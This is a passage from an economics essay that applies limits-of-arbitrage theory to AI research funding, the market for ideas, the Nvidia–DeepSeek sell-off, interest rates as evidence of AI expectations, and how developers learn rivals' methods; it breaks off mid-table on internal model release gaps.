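Shleifer and Vishny show in *The Limits of Arbitrage* (1997) that even a very safe trade can require a lot of money. In their example, two identical contracts on German government bonds sell for 240,000 marks in London and 245,000 in Frankfurt. A trader who buys in London and sells in Frankfurt will gain 5,000 marks when the prices meet. But the exchanges require deposits of 6,500 marks, and if the Frankfurt price first rises to 250,000, the trader has to pay in another 5,000. A trader who can't find that money must close the position at a loss, even though the original judgment was right.

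Most people who understand such trades don't have enough money of their own, so they manage other people's. Their clients know little about the trades, partly because managers keep their methods secret to prevent imitation. After a loss, the clients can't tell whether the manager was unlucky or incompetent, so it is reasonable for them to withdraw some of their money, even if the loss came from a mispricing that widened and now offers a larger profit.

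Shleifer and Vishny's model has one unit of an asset, whose true value V everyone in the market will know in period 3. Pessimistic noise traders spend V − S₁ on it in period 1 and V − S₂ in period 2, where S measures their pessimism. Specialists who already know V have funds of F₁ and then F₂. In the simplest case they invest everything, and the price of the single unit is the total that both groups spend on it:

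p₁ = V − S₁ + F₁

p₂ = V − S₂ + F₂

The specialists' funds in period 2 depend on how well they have done so far:

F₂ = F₁ × (a × p₂/p₁ + 1 − a)

Here *a* measures how strongly the specialists' funds respond to their results. If *a* = 1, their funds change only through gains and losses on their trades. If *a* is greater than 1, clients also withdraw money after a loss and add money after a gain.

Let V = 1, S₁ = 0.3, S₂ = 0.4, F₁ = 0.2 and a = 1.2. The first price is 1 − 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.90. In period 2 a lower price reduces the specialists' funds, and smaller funds reduce the price, so the two have to be solved together:

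p₂ = 0.6 + 0.2 × (1.2 × p₂/0.9 − 0.2)

The solution is a price of about 0.76 and funds of about 0.16.

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 2 with steady funds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimism | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Specialists' funds | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Price | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Return from holding until period 3 | 11% | 31% | 25% |

The return on offer has almost tripled, but the specialists have less to invest, so they sell some of the asset and their holding falls from 0.222 units to 0.214. If their funds had stayed at 0.2, they would have bought more and the price would have been 0.80.

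Withdrawals cause only a small part of this difference. If a were 1, the price would still fall to 0.77, because the specialists could not replace the money they had lost. Withdrawals matter much more when clients are nervous. At a = 3, they would withdraw all their remaining money, and the price would fall to 0.60, the level set by the pessimists alone.

Specialists who foresee this danger keep some money in reserve. In the example, they invest everything in period 1 only if the chance of deeper pessimism is below about 35%. If the chance is 50%, they invest 0.174, and the first price is 0.874 instead of 0.90. The current mispricing is then larger because specialists fear a wider one later, even though no client has withdrawn money yet.

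Shleifer and Vishny accept that funding based on past results can sometimes help correct prices. If a price recovers gradually, the specialists' early gains attract more money, which speeds up the correction. Their main result concerns extreme mispricings, where the specialists have already invested everything. They also expect older funds with good reputations to suffer less, because clients will forgive them a bad year.

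### Other obstacles to correcting a price

Traders who use their own money can face a similar danger. *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1990) describes two assets that pay identical, certain dividends. One always sells for 1, while the price of the other moves with the opinions of noise traders. If noise traders are gloomy today, they may be gloomier tomorrow, so a rational trader who will have to sell tomorrow bets only modestly against them. This noise-trader risk can keep the two prices apart. The argument depends on short horizons. Gromb and Vayanos (2010), in *Limits of Arbitrage*, note that traders who lived indefinitely could buy the cheaper asset and hold it, which would bring the prices together.

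Short sellers have to find a lender, pay a fee, deposit more money if the price rises and return the asset whenever the lender wants it back. In Gromb and Vayanos's model, a cost of c per share raises the price of an asset in heavy demand by c. Edward Miller argued in 1977 that if short selling is impossible, the price reflects the views of optimists. Yudkowsky's inexploitable housing market illustrates this. Douglas Diamond and Robert Verrecchia later showed that the price need not be too high if buyers take into account that some pessimists cannot trade.

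Traders who together have enough money to correct a price may also fail to do so because they don't act at the same time. *Bubbles and Crashes* (Abreu and Brunnermeier, 2003) models a bubble that bursts early only if enough rational traders sell. They discover the overpricing one after another, and none knows who else has noticed. A trader who sells immediately misses the rest of the rise, while one who waits too long loses those gains in the crash. Each therefore waits for a while, and the bubble can keep growing long after all of them know about it. Stanley Druckenmiller, who managed an $8.2 billion fund for George Soros, held internet shares although he knew that technology shares were overvalued. He later said, "We thought it was the eighth inning, and it was the ninth." He resigned in April 2000 as his losses mounted. The Tiger fund had refused to buy technology shares and closed because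 its returns could not keep up.

### 3Com and Palm

A defender of efficiency can usually answer a claim of mispricing by questioning the model of normal returns. *Can the Market Add and Subtract?* (Lamont and Thaler, 2003) examines a case that requires no such model. Palm, which made hand-held computers, belonged to 3Com, a profitable seller of network equipment. On March 2, 2000, 3Com sold about 5% of Palm to the public. It planned to give the other 95% to its shareholders before the end of the year, at about 1.525 Palm shares for each 3Com share.

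Anyone who bought a 3Com share was therefore buying 1.525 Palm shares and a part of 3Com's other business. That business could not be worth less than nothing, and it included more than $10 a share in cash and securities. Palm closed at $95.06 on its first day, so a 3Com share should have cost at least

1.525 × $95.06 = $145.

3Com closed at $81.81, down from $104.13 the day before. At the new closing prices, the market valued the rest of the company at −$63 a share, or −$22 billion in total.

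In principle, a trader could buy 100 shares of 3Com for $8,181, borrow about 152 Palm shares and sell them for roughly $14,500. When 3Com distributed its Palm shares, the trader could use them to repay the loan. The trader would make about $6,300, before the cost of borrowing, and still own 100 shares in the rest of 3Com. The *Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Times* discussed the mispricing the day after Palm's initial public offering, but it lasted for months.

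Palm shares were hard to borrow. The brokerage firms and institutions that controlled much of the stock generally agreed not to lend it immediately after the sale. 3Com had legal and tax reasons not to lend its 95%. Individuals owned more than half of the publicly traded shares, and the lending market was not set up to use shares in their accounts. Traders who did find shares paid up to 35% a year to borrow them in July.

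Option prices suggest that the full cost of betting against Palm was even higher. On March 17 Palm traded at $55.25, but someone who used options to bet against it until November effectively sold it for about $39. Lamont and Thaler calculated that at the price implied by six-month options, the rest of 3Com was worth $1.56 a share. This was suspiciously little but no longer negative, so most of the obvious profit had disappeared. Lamont made money from a few remaining gaps in option prices, though he and Thaler suspected such opportunities were very limited in size.

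The mispricing shrank as Palm shares became easier to borrow, which fits Lamont and Thaler's explanation well. In March, traders had sold short 19% of the publicly traded Palm shares. By mid-July the figure was 148%, which is possible because a buyer can lend the same share again. The implied value of the rest of 3Com was positive by then.

Short-selling costs explain why traders did not correct the price, but not why anyone paid $95 for a Palm share when they could get the same thing for less by buying 3Com shares. Lamont and Thaler attribute that to irrational or ignorant buyers. Such extreme cases are rare. Among 18 similar share sales between 1996 and 2000, they found six in which share prices clearly implied a negative value for the rest of the parent company, all involving technology companies. By Malkiel's definition, the market was still close to efficient because hardly anyone could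 profit from the mispricing, even though one of the market's best-known prices was plainly wrong.

### Researchers who depend on funders

An AI researcher with a better training method needs computing power, time and usually a funder. The funder is in much the same position as a fund manager's client, and relies on recent results because the method is hard to judge directly. The researcher may also be reluctant to explain the method in detail, in case the funder takes the idea. After two disappointing experiments, the funder can't easily tell whether the method is bad, the researcher is incompetent or the experiments were too small.

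A large company that pays for research from its own revenue avoids some of this problem, but somebody still has to divide its computing power among its researchers. Shleifer and Vishny point out that the head of a trading firm may doubt a subordinate's ability and close a losing position too early. A research director who doubts a researcher's ability could likewise end a project too early. A researcher with a long record of success will probably get more patience, as an established fund does.

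The comparison fails in one important way. The expected profit from trading against a mispricing rises as the mispricing widens, whereas a failed experiment is usually evidence that the method is less likely to work, so a funder who stops paying may be right.

Shleifer and Vishny's model applies better when a method falls behind because of work on its rivals. Two methods might perform equally well today, even though one would become 20% better than the other if both received the same effort. If nearly everyone works on the method with less potential and improves it by 30% in a year, while two people improve the other by 5%, the method with more potential will look like a failure, although its potential has not changed. Its supporters then lose funding because other people are enthusiastic about its rival, much as specialists lose clients when noise traders become more pessimistic.

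Nobody can sell short a mistaken research direction, so spending on it depends mainly on the people who believe in it, just as Palm's share price depended mainly on the investors who believed in Palm. This can waste a great deal of money on a bad idea, but it leaves a good idea untested only if the bad one uses computing power and researchers that the good one needs.

Developers might also stay with a method they expect to reach its limits, because rivals who keep using it will win customers in the meantime. This only loosely resembles the bubble in Abreu and Brunnermeier's model, because a bubble continues until enough traders sell, whereas a better training method can work for the first developer who uses it.

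### When a working model proves itself

Defenders of efficiency can argue that correct researchers are in a stronger position than correct traders. A trader who has to sell next year profits only if others come to agree by then. A researcher who has built a better model does not have to persuade anyone that the theory behind it is right, because customers can try the model and rivals can measure its performance. One researcher with enough money for a demonstration may therefore be able to correct a mistake shared by the whole field.

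This argument is convincing when a demonstration is cheap and sceptics already accept the test. In 2012 most image-recognition researchers preferred other methods to neural networks. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto spent five or six days training a neural network on two graphics processors (GPUs) made for video games. In that year's ImageNet contest, where programs identify objects in photographs, their error rate was 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the next-best entry. Most of the field switched to neural networks within a few years. Kojima's added sentence was even easier to demonstrate, with an experiment that cost about $20.

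However, neural networks were decades old by 2012. The Toronto team's demonstration needed fast chips and more than a million labelled photographs, and earlier supporters of the method had neither. They may have been right for years without being able to prove it. A working model can settle an argument quickly once somebody has the resources to build one, but that may be long after the first person had good reason to believe in the method.

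The defence is much weaker for methods that are better only at large scale. Suppose a new method is 5% worse than the standard one in a $1 million test, equally good in a $10 million test and 15% better in a $100 million test. A funder who pays for each stage only if the previous one succeeded will stop after the first. The researcher may be certain of the $100 million result but have no cheap way to demonstrate it.

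In 2020, Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google applied the transformer to images. Trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs, it was a few percentage points less accurate than established networks of similar size. It overtook them only after training on much larger collections, including a private Google collection of 300 million images. A university team without such a collection could easily have given up after the first result.

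About two months later, though, Hugo Touvron and colleagues at Facebook used a better training procedure to train a similar network on the 1.3 million photographs alone. It reached competitive accuracy in less than three days on a single computer. A cheap demonstration had been possible, but researchers found it only after Google's expensive one had shown that it was worth looking for.

Developers can sometimes avoid the expensive test by trying a method at several small sizes. If it is 5% worse at $1 million but only 2% worse at $4 million, the shrinking gap is a reason to continue. This works when performance changes steadily with size, so it would have been less useful for Kojima's added sentence, which helped small models much less than large ones.

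### What researchers can afford to test

Recent evidence on access to computing comes mainly from published papers. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined 5,889 papers on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots. Eight leading conferences accepted these papers between 2022 and 2024. The median paper used four GPUs, although only about a sixth of papers reported the number. Studies of pre-training, in which developers first train a model on a large body of data, used significantly more GPUs than other studies but made up only 13% of the papers. Almost half were about running finished models.

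In 2024 Apoorv Khandelwal and colleagues estimated that four data-center GPUs could train a language model with a billion parameters on 300 billion tokens in 18 days. But the language model Chinchilla had 70 times as many parameters and was trained on almost five times as many tokens, so it needed over 300 times as much computation. The same four GPUs would need about 16 years to train it, assuming it fit in their memory. A typical team can therefore test an idea on a small model but can't directly check whether it works on a large one.

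The share of pre-training papers is small, as one would expect if researchers avoid questions they can't afford to study. But it could also be small because companies that can afford pre-training keep their results secret, or because many researchers are more interested in what finished models can do.

*More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) provides contrary evidence. The researchers collected 13,921 papers from three leading conferences on language processing between 2020 and 2025, and measured computing resources by the GPU power each paper reported. Among the 2020 to 2023 papers with usable figures, the fifth with the most GPU power had 84–90% of the total but received only 27–32% of the citations and 20–33% of the awards. After adjustment for factors such as year and topic, papers with ten times as much GPU power ranked only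 about 3.5 percentage points higher in citations.

These results suggest that a researcher with modest equipment can still demonstrate an idea that others notice, which supports the argument that good work proves itself. But a citation shows that another researcher found a paper useful, and is weak evidence of how much the idea would improve a leading AI system.

More seriously, both studies cover only research that somebody carried out. Suppose 100 researchers each have one idea that needs four GPUs and another that needs four thousand. If they all test only the four-GPU idea and publish the results, the data will show no relationship between computing power and success, even though half of the ideas remain untested.

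Hao and colleagues' survey hints at how much work is missing from the published record. They had both published and self-reported GPU numbers for 140 papers, and for 46% of them the first author reported using more GPUs than the paper did. Some respondents' comments suggested that the difference came from experiments they had left out of the paper. Those researchers could afford to run the experiments, but others may not be able to.

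Someone could measure what a shortage of computing prevents by giving a large amount of it to randomly chosen researchers and comparing their projects with those of similar researchers who received none. If the first group mostly ran larger versions of the same experiments, the shortage would not be preventing researchers from testing many new ideas. If the first group tested methods that the others had also thought of but lacked the computing to try, that would be direct evidence that good ideas can remain unused because the people who have them cannot act.

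## What is lost when ideas have no price and are hard to sell

Researchers who can't afford to test an idea rarely sell it to a company that can, and economists have been explaining why since the 1960s. If ideas were as easy to sell as shares, it would not matter much that the people with good ideas often lack computing power.

Friedrich Hayek used the example of tin to explain what a market price does in his 1945 essay, *The Use of Knowledge in Society*. When a tin mine closes or somebody finds a new use for tin, the price rises and manufacturers all over the world use less of it, though few of them know why it rose. A share price combines scattered knowledge in a similar way. Suppose a share trades at $100. One trader learns that sales are growing, which is worth $5 a share, and another learns that a lawsuit against the company will fail, which is worth $2. Both buy, and the price moves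 towards $107, though neither trader knows both facts.

Suppose two engineers at different AI companies each have some reason to believe in a neglected training method. One has seen it work on a small model. The other knows that a well-known failed attempt had a programming error. Together they would have a good case for a larger test, but each alone has only a hunch, and there is no public price that rises as they become more confident.

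### Why an idea is hard to sell

Kenneth Arrow identified the basic difficulty in a 1962 paper on the economics of invention. A buyer can't judge what information is worth without seeing it, and once she has seen it, she doesn't need to pay. Suppose a researcher offers to tell a developer, for $10 million, how to cut its training costs by a fifth. If the method fits in one sentence, the researcher can't demonstrate it without giving it away. The developer may also reply, perhaps truthfully, that its own staff had already thought of it.

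An inventor selling an idea has some protection if there are other potential buyers. James Anton and Dennis Yao showed in 1994 that the inventor can reveal the idea to one buyer and then threaten to tell a competitor. If the idea is worth $100 million to a buyer who alone has it, but $30 million once a rival has it too, the buyer should be willing to pay up to $70 million for the inventor's silence. The threat doesn't work if the rival already knows the idea.

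Paul Romer emphasized another difficulty in *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990). Ideas are non-rival, meaning that one person's use of an idea doesn't prevent anybody else from using it. A computer chip can do only one developer's work at a time, but every developer can use the same training method at once. Let A stand for the ideas a company uses and X for its ordinary inputs, such as chips, electricity and labour. A company that doubles its ordinary inputs can double its output without any new ideas:

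F(A, 2X) = 2F(A, X).

If output rises in proportion to X in this way, and the company pays for each unit of X what that unit adds to output, those payments use up all of its output and leave nothing to pay for ideas, A. Perfect competition therefore can't reward the discovery of ideas. For discovery to be rewarded, someone has to be able to charge more for an idea than the cost of an extra use, which is close to zero.

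Joshua Gans and Scott Stern asked in a 2010 article, *Is There a Market for Ideas?*, why trade in ideas is so limited. They started from the economist Alvin Roth's view that, to work well, a market needs many buyers and sellers at the same time, enough opportunity to compare offers, and safety for people who reveal what they have. A seller of an idea would like several companies to bid for it, but every bidder who hears the idea may use it, and the more companies know it, the less it is worth to each of them. The seller therefore tends to negotiate with one company at a time, which leaves no competing bids and no public price. Many ideas are also worth little without other ideas, so a buyer may need several such deals to succeed.

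Gans and Stern noted that ideas circulate freely in open science, where the price is zero and researchers receive credit instead of money. This gets ideas to the people who can use them, but it does not show a company how much any idea is worth.

### Trading ideas that others can steal

The same problem exists within finance. Shleifer and Vishny's specialists run short of money because their clients can't understand their trades. Kondo and Papanikolaou, in *Financial Relationships and the Limits to Arbitrage*, consider a bank that fully understands the trade. A trader with little money discovers two assets that will pay the same amount but have different prices. The bank could finance a much larger trade, but once it hears the idea, it can make the trade itself. Courts can't easily judge what the two sides told each other, so the trader has to rely on the bank's concern for its reputation.

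In the model, noise traders create an imbalance of ξ between the two assets, and each unit of imbalance moves the prices apart by λ. A trader who had enough money and no competition would buy ξ/4 of the cheap asset and sell as much of the expensive one. This would halve the price gap to λξ/2 and earn

(ξ/4) × (λξ/2) = λξ²/8.

Doubling the imbalance quadruples the profit. A bank that steals an idea loses future business with other traders, but the value of that business depends on the average idea, not the one it has just heard. It can therefore resist stealing ordinary ideas but not the most profitable ones. Traders foresee this, so they keep their best ideas to themselves and invest too little in them. Competition between banks makes the problem worse, because a bank that earns less from honest business has less to lose by cheating.

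*Deliberate Limits to Arbitrage* (Makarov and Plantin, 2012) reaches a similar conclusion for traders who together have plenty of money. In its model, a trader knows a technique for finding opportunities but can hold only one position at a time. She could pass a spare opportunity to another trader only by explaining it, which would let him use the technique himself.

Suppose there are two opportunities at any time, each takes an average of one year to find and lasts an average of one year, and traders discount future profits at 5% a year. By Makarov and Plantin's formulas, two traders who know the technique and share what they find will together earn almost 80% more than one who keeps it secret, but each will earn about 11% less than a lone trader would. A trader who knows the technique will therefore share it only if the other trader pays enough for the position to cover her loss, and he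 may refuse because he can now search for himself. The model predicts this secrecy for opportunities that are neither very quick nor very slow to pay off, and for a wider range of payoff times when opportunities are easy to find.

Some fund managers share ideas more openly than these models may seem to predict. *Information Exchange and the Limits of Arbitrage* (Gray, 2008) describes managers sharing ideas on conference calls, at meetings and on a private website that opened in 2000. Gray's evidence about their motives comes largely from anonymous interviews, but he also offers a reason to share. A manager who trades on several people's ideas is less exposed to a bad loss on any one idea, and so less likely to lose frightened clients.

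The two accounts are compatible if managers mostly share ideas that they can use only once. An argument that one company's shares are too cheap does little to help a manager find the next bargain, and a manager who has already bought the shares gains when others follow and push up the price. Makarov and Plantin expect traders to talk openly in such cases. A training method is more like the search technique, because a developer can use it again in every new model. The developer also does not gain from imitators in the way an early buyer of shares does, because the method has no price for them to push up.

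### Patents, licences, acquisitions and pay

A patent is the standard solution to Arrow's problem because the inventor describes the idea in public and the law still requires others to pay for using it. Gans, Stern and David Hsu found evidence in 2008 that this protection helps. Start-ups became roughly 70–80% more likely to sign a licensing deal in a given period once the patent office had confirmed what their patents would cover.

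Patents work less well for training methods, because rivals train their models in their own data centres, where the patent's owner can't easily see which methods they use. Google obtained an American patent on the transformer in 2019, but its competitors built their language models on the same design, and no market price for the transformer ever appeared.

Deals to license AI technology have often included hiring staff. In 2024 Google agreed to pay a reported $2.7 billion in a deal with the chatbot company Character.AI. Google received a licence to Character.AI's technology, and the company's founders, one of whom had helped invent the transformer at Google, returned to work there. The amount also had to satisfy Character.AI's investors, so it is impossible to say how much of it Google paid for any particular method.

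The acquisition that came closest to pricing an idea followed the 2012 ImageNet contest, when Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton formed a company with no products and auctioned it. According to *Genius Makers*, a 2021 history by the journalist Cade Metz, Google won with a bid of $44 million, against Baidu, Microsoft and DeepMind. But the researchers had already published their method, and the bidders could have used it for free. They were bidding for people who knew how to make neural networks work and might improve them. The auction also came after the contest had persuaded many sceptics, so the price was much less informative than a high price a few years earlier would have been.

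It is also hard to tell from a researcher's pay which ideas an employer values. In 2025 the *New York Times* reported that Meta had offered a 24-year-old researcher about $250 million over four years. Other companies could infer that Meta expected a great deal from him, but not which of his ideas it valued. The offer may even have reflected ideas he had not had yet.

### Research in share prices

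Many companies that do research have publicly traded shares, so investors' reactions might reveal what their inventions are worth. Leonid Kogan, Papanikolaou and two colleagues tested this in *Technological Innovation, Resource Allocation, and Growth* (2017), with American patents granted between 1926 and 2010. For each patent, they measured how the owner's shares moved relative to the market over three days, starting on the day the patent office announced it.

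Two adjustments turn this movement into an estimate of the patent's value. First, a statistical model estimates how much of the movement is due to the patent, since most of it is not. Second, the result is divided by 0.44. Investors already knew that the company had probably applied for a patent, and about 56% of applications succeeded, so an announcement should add only the remaining 44% of the patent's value to the share price. The median patent was worth an estimated $3.2 million in 1982 dollars, and the average about $10 million. Patents with higher estimated values later received more citations from other patents, which suggests that investors could partly distinguish important inventions from unimportant ones.

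Estimating patent values from share prices works better for averages over many patents than for any single one. Suppose a company worth $100 billion receives a patent worth $10 million. Its shares should rise by less than 0.01%, but they may easily move 2% in three days for other reasons. The model assumes that every patent has a positive value, so it gives a positive estimate even if the shares fall. When a company receives several patents on the same day, the method divides the total equally among them.

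The estimates also measure only what a patent is worth to its owner. If rivals can copy an invention freely, it may be very useful but add almost nothing to the inventor's share price. Whitney's cotton gin, for example, would have looked unimportant by this measure.

Lauren Cohen, Karl Diether and Christopher Malloy found in *Misvaluing Innovation* (2013) that investors also neglected public information about companies' research. They used up to eight years of each company's accounts to estimate how strongly its sales had grown after earlier spending on research. Among companies that were spending heavily on research, a trader who bought shares in those with good records and sold short those with poor ones would have earned about 11% a year from 1980 to 2009, after adjustment for risk. The companies with good records also went on to produce more patents, citations and new products.

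Anyone with the published accounts could have done this calculation. Yet for almost thirty years investors seem to have given too little weight to whether a company's earlier research had worked, though the profit from doing so may have shrunk after publication, as with other anomalies. If investors overlooked that record, they are unlikely to have judged individual methods inside the same companies well.

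### Nvidia and DeepSeek

On January 27, 2025, Nvidia's shares fell 17%, from $142.62 to $118.42. The company lost about $590 billion in value, more than any American company had ever lost in a day. Most commentators attributed the fall to DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose R1 model performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on many reasoning tests. DeepSeek had built R1 on its V3 model, and it reported that the computing for V3's final training run cost $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. If developers could train good models so cheaply, they might buy fewer of Nvidia's chips.

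Almost all of this was public before January 27. DeepSeek had published the V3 report, with the cost figure, in late December and the R1 paper on January 20. American markets were open on the next four days, and Nvidia's shares rose that week. Over the weekend, DeepSeek's chatbot became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store, and Nvidia's shares fell on Monday.

Investors' late reaction to DeepSeek can be defended as efficient, because they needed time to check its claims and the app's popularity was itself news. An earlier late reaction to published research is harder to defend. *Contagious Speculation and a Cure for Cancer* (Gur Huberman and Tomer Regev, 2001) describes how the journal *Nature* reported a promising cancer treatment in November 1997, licensed to a small company named EntreMed. Newspapers covered the result at the time. On Sunday, May 3, 1998, the *New York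 Times* put the same research on its front page, and EntreMed's shares rose from about $12 at Friday's close to near $52 at Monday's. The article drew more attention to the research but added almost nothing that was not already public.

Even a trader who understood the V3 report at once would have found it hard to profit from it. Nvidia closed at about $137 on December 27 and about $149 on January 6, so a short sale would have lost 9% within two weeks before it made any money. The trader would also have had to guess which way the price would move. Cheaper training reduces the number of chips needed for each model, but it may also lead people to train and use many more models. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argued at the time that demand would grow for this reason. Nvidia's shares rose about 9% the day after the January sell-off, and in July 2025 it became the first company worth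 $4 trillion. Much else had happened by then, so its later success doesn't prove that the sellers in January were wrong.

DeepSeek had no publicly traded shares, so investors' opinion of its methods appeared in the share price of a supplier. Nobody could tell from the $590 billion fall in that supplier's value which of the many methods in the two papers were worth copying. V3 used low-precision arithmetic and activated only a small part of the network for each word, while R1 learned to reason through rewards for answers that a computer could check. A developer had to read the papers and run experiments to judge them.

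It was also unusual. Andrews and Farboodi examined how Nvidia's shares and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, moved around 30 releases of leading AI models. Except for brief periods early in the weeks they studied, neither moved more than chance would explain.

### What interest rates reveal about AI

Interest rates offer the most direct evidence of what investors expect from AI. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish based their original argument on a standard formula for the real interest rate:

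r = ρ + γg.

Here g is the expected growth of consumption, and γ measures how much people want to even out consumption over time. The term ρ combines impatience with the yearly chance of death. If ρ is 1% and γ is 1, growth of 2% a year implies a real rate of 3%, while growth of 30% a year implies 31%. At the end of 2022, the 30-year real rate in the United States was 1.6%. Chow and colleagues roughly estimated that if investors were wrong, someone could make at least $1 trillion in American government bonds.

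Earlier studies had found only a weak relationship between growth and real rates, so the formula needs evidence. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) used inflation-linked bonds, which measure real rates more directly, and surveys of expected inflation in 89 countries. It found that higher expected growth was associated with higher long-term real rates. One of its tests used the patent values estimated by Kogan and colleagues as a source of news about growth.

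Rates have risen since then. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin put the 30-year real rate at 2.75% on March 31, 2026, the highest in 20 or 25 years. He still thought the rate was far too low for investors to expect 30% annual growth soon with any confidence.

How much confidence it rules out depends on how long the bond lasts. Suppose there is a probability p that, before the bond matures, AI either kills everyone or makes people so rich that the repayment is worthless to them. If investors judge only by what the repayment is worth to them, the bond's price falls by a fraction p, and over T years this raises its annual yield by

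−ln(1 − p)/T.

| Probability of an extreme outcome before the bond matures | Rise in a 10-year yield | Rise in a 30-year yield |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 20% | 2.2 points | 0.7 points |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |

A 50% chance of an extreme outcome within ten years would be very hard to reconcile with actual interest rates. But a 20% chance within thirty years would add only 0.7 percentage points to rates, which ordinary changes in government borrowing or monetary policy could easily hide. On this model, low rates are good evidence that investors don't confidently expect an extreme outcome soon, but weak evidence about whether they expect one with less certainty or further in the future.

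The recent rise doesn't seem to come from news about AI models either. In "Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?", Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) studied the natural rate of interest, the real short-term rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances had passed. Many estimates of it have risen by about one percentage point since 2020. They found that four estimates based on bond prices fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points over the three-day periods around major AI releases, so the rise happened at other times. News about government budgets explained about a fifth of the rise, and they called the rest a puzzle. Their method would miss AI news that arrived between releases, such as plans for new data centres. Halperin thinks companies' heavy borrowing for these centres is probably already pushing rates up.

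Low interest rates may also be compatible with very fast growth. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a paper by Caleb Maresca. He models an economy in which households differ and AI can do most human work. In his main calculations, growth rises from 2% to 11% a year while the risk-free rate falls to almost zero. If his model is right, Chow and colleagues' formula gives the wrong sign for the change in interest rates.

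Andrews and Farboodi found that yields fell on average around AI releases, but this result is less certain than the averages suggest. Yields began to fall 10 to 15 trading days before the release, perhaps because outside testers already had access to some models. To find out whether chance could explain the falls, they repeated the calculation 5,000 times with random dates from the same years. After they corrected for testing many bonds, the probability of falls this large by chance was about 4% when they looked 15 trading days either side of a release, and 13% for 30 days either side. For the 17 releases that coincided with earlier forecasts for general AI, the probabilities were 0.7% and 4%.

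*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, by Daniel Björkegren, did not find the same pattern in a larger sample of 47 models, 23 of them open. It found no meaningful difference between releases that brought forecasts forward and releases that pushed them back. Yields fell by roughly 0.1 points around closed releases and rose by roughly the same amount around open ones, so the average over all releases was close to zero. Open and closed models use similar technology, so if yields do respond differently to them, investors may be reacting to who will profit from AI or how quickly it will spread. Investors can form a view on either without knowing anything about training methods.

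## How much AI developers can see of one another's methods

Traders all see the same price, but an AI developer has to piece together what its rivals know from what they publish, sell or let slip.

### How methods get out

AI developers usually learn the most about one another's methods from published papers. Google's competitors could build on the transformer from the 2017 paper that introduced it, without seeing Google's code. But papers seldom report failed attempts or every setting that mattered, so readers still have to experiment.

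Rivals can download an open-weight model, study its design, run it and train it further. They can't work out from the parameters exactly what text the developer trained it on or which experiments led to the final version.

Rivals also learn from how a product behaves. When OpenAI released o1, it announced that it had used reinforcement learning and that the model's scores rose when it had longer to think. It did not publish the method, and it hid the model's full reasoning from users, partly for competitive reasons. Four months later DeepSeek released R1 and explained how it had trained a similar model. R1 scored 139.7 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's combined score from many tests, compared with 135.8 for the first preview of o1 and 142.7 for the full version. DeepSeek had published related work on mathematics before o1 appeared, but o1 was good evidence that the approach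 would work on a large scale.

Researchers who change jobs take with them much of what papers omit, including what failed. California, where many of the leading developers are based, doesn't enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor. Meta hired heavily from its rivals in the summer of 2025. In April 2025 its best new model was about 12 ECI points behind the leader, and a year later the gap was about 6 points. Meta also spent enormous sums on computing, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from what the new staff knew.

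A developer can also train its model on the answers of a rival's model. This practice, known as distillation, can pass on some of the rival model's abilities without revealing how its developer produced them. In March 2023, Rohan Taori and colleagues at Stanford used an OpenAI model to write 52,000 examples for less than $500, and trained a small Meta model on them, which then behaved much like the OpenAI model in casual use. Arnav Gudibande and colleagues at Berkeley later found that models trained this way imitated the original's style well but gained little ability on tasks that the examples didn't cover. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling its models on a much larger scale, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges.

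Information also leaked quickly in older industries. In 1985 the economist Edwin Mansfield reported, from a survey of 100 American companies, that rivals typically knew the details of a new product or process within about a year.

### What developers disclose about training

OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size and the amount and sources of its training data. The company's 2023 report on GPT-4 gave none of these, citing competition and safety.

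*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies out of 100 on what they disclosed, from data and computing to the effects of their products. The average was about 41. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 36, while IBM scored 95. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing used in training, how people used their models, and the effects of that use. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* adds that Meta published no technical report for Llama 4 and that Google released its documents for Gemini 2.5 late.

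The average had been 58 a year earlier. Some of this fall comes from changes in the index, which used new indicators and included new companies. But individual companies also became more secretive. In 2024, AI21 Labs, one of the highest scorers, disclosed how much computing power it used to train its model, but in 2025 it did not.

The index is a poor measure of how much a rival can learn, because it also counts disclosures that would not help anyone build a model, such as policies for users. The three most influential developers of open-weight models, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, averaged only 30. Yet although DeepSeek kept its training data secret, its papers on V3 and R1 described valuable methods that other developers could try, and anyone could download the models.

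### Models that only their developers can use

Outsiders can't learn anything from a model's behaviour while only its developer is using it. Developers rarely say when they start using a new model internally, so it is hard to tell how long this period lasts, though a few dates give a lower limit.

| Model | Earliest known date | Public release | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Training finished in August 2022 | March 2023 | About seven months |
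| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI announced results from an internal version on August 1, 2026 | Early September 2026 | At least one month |
| Model that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem | At work in the first days of September 2026 | No date given by October 6 | At least a month |

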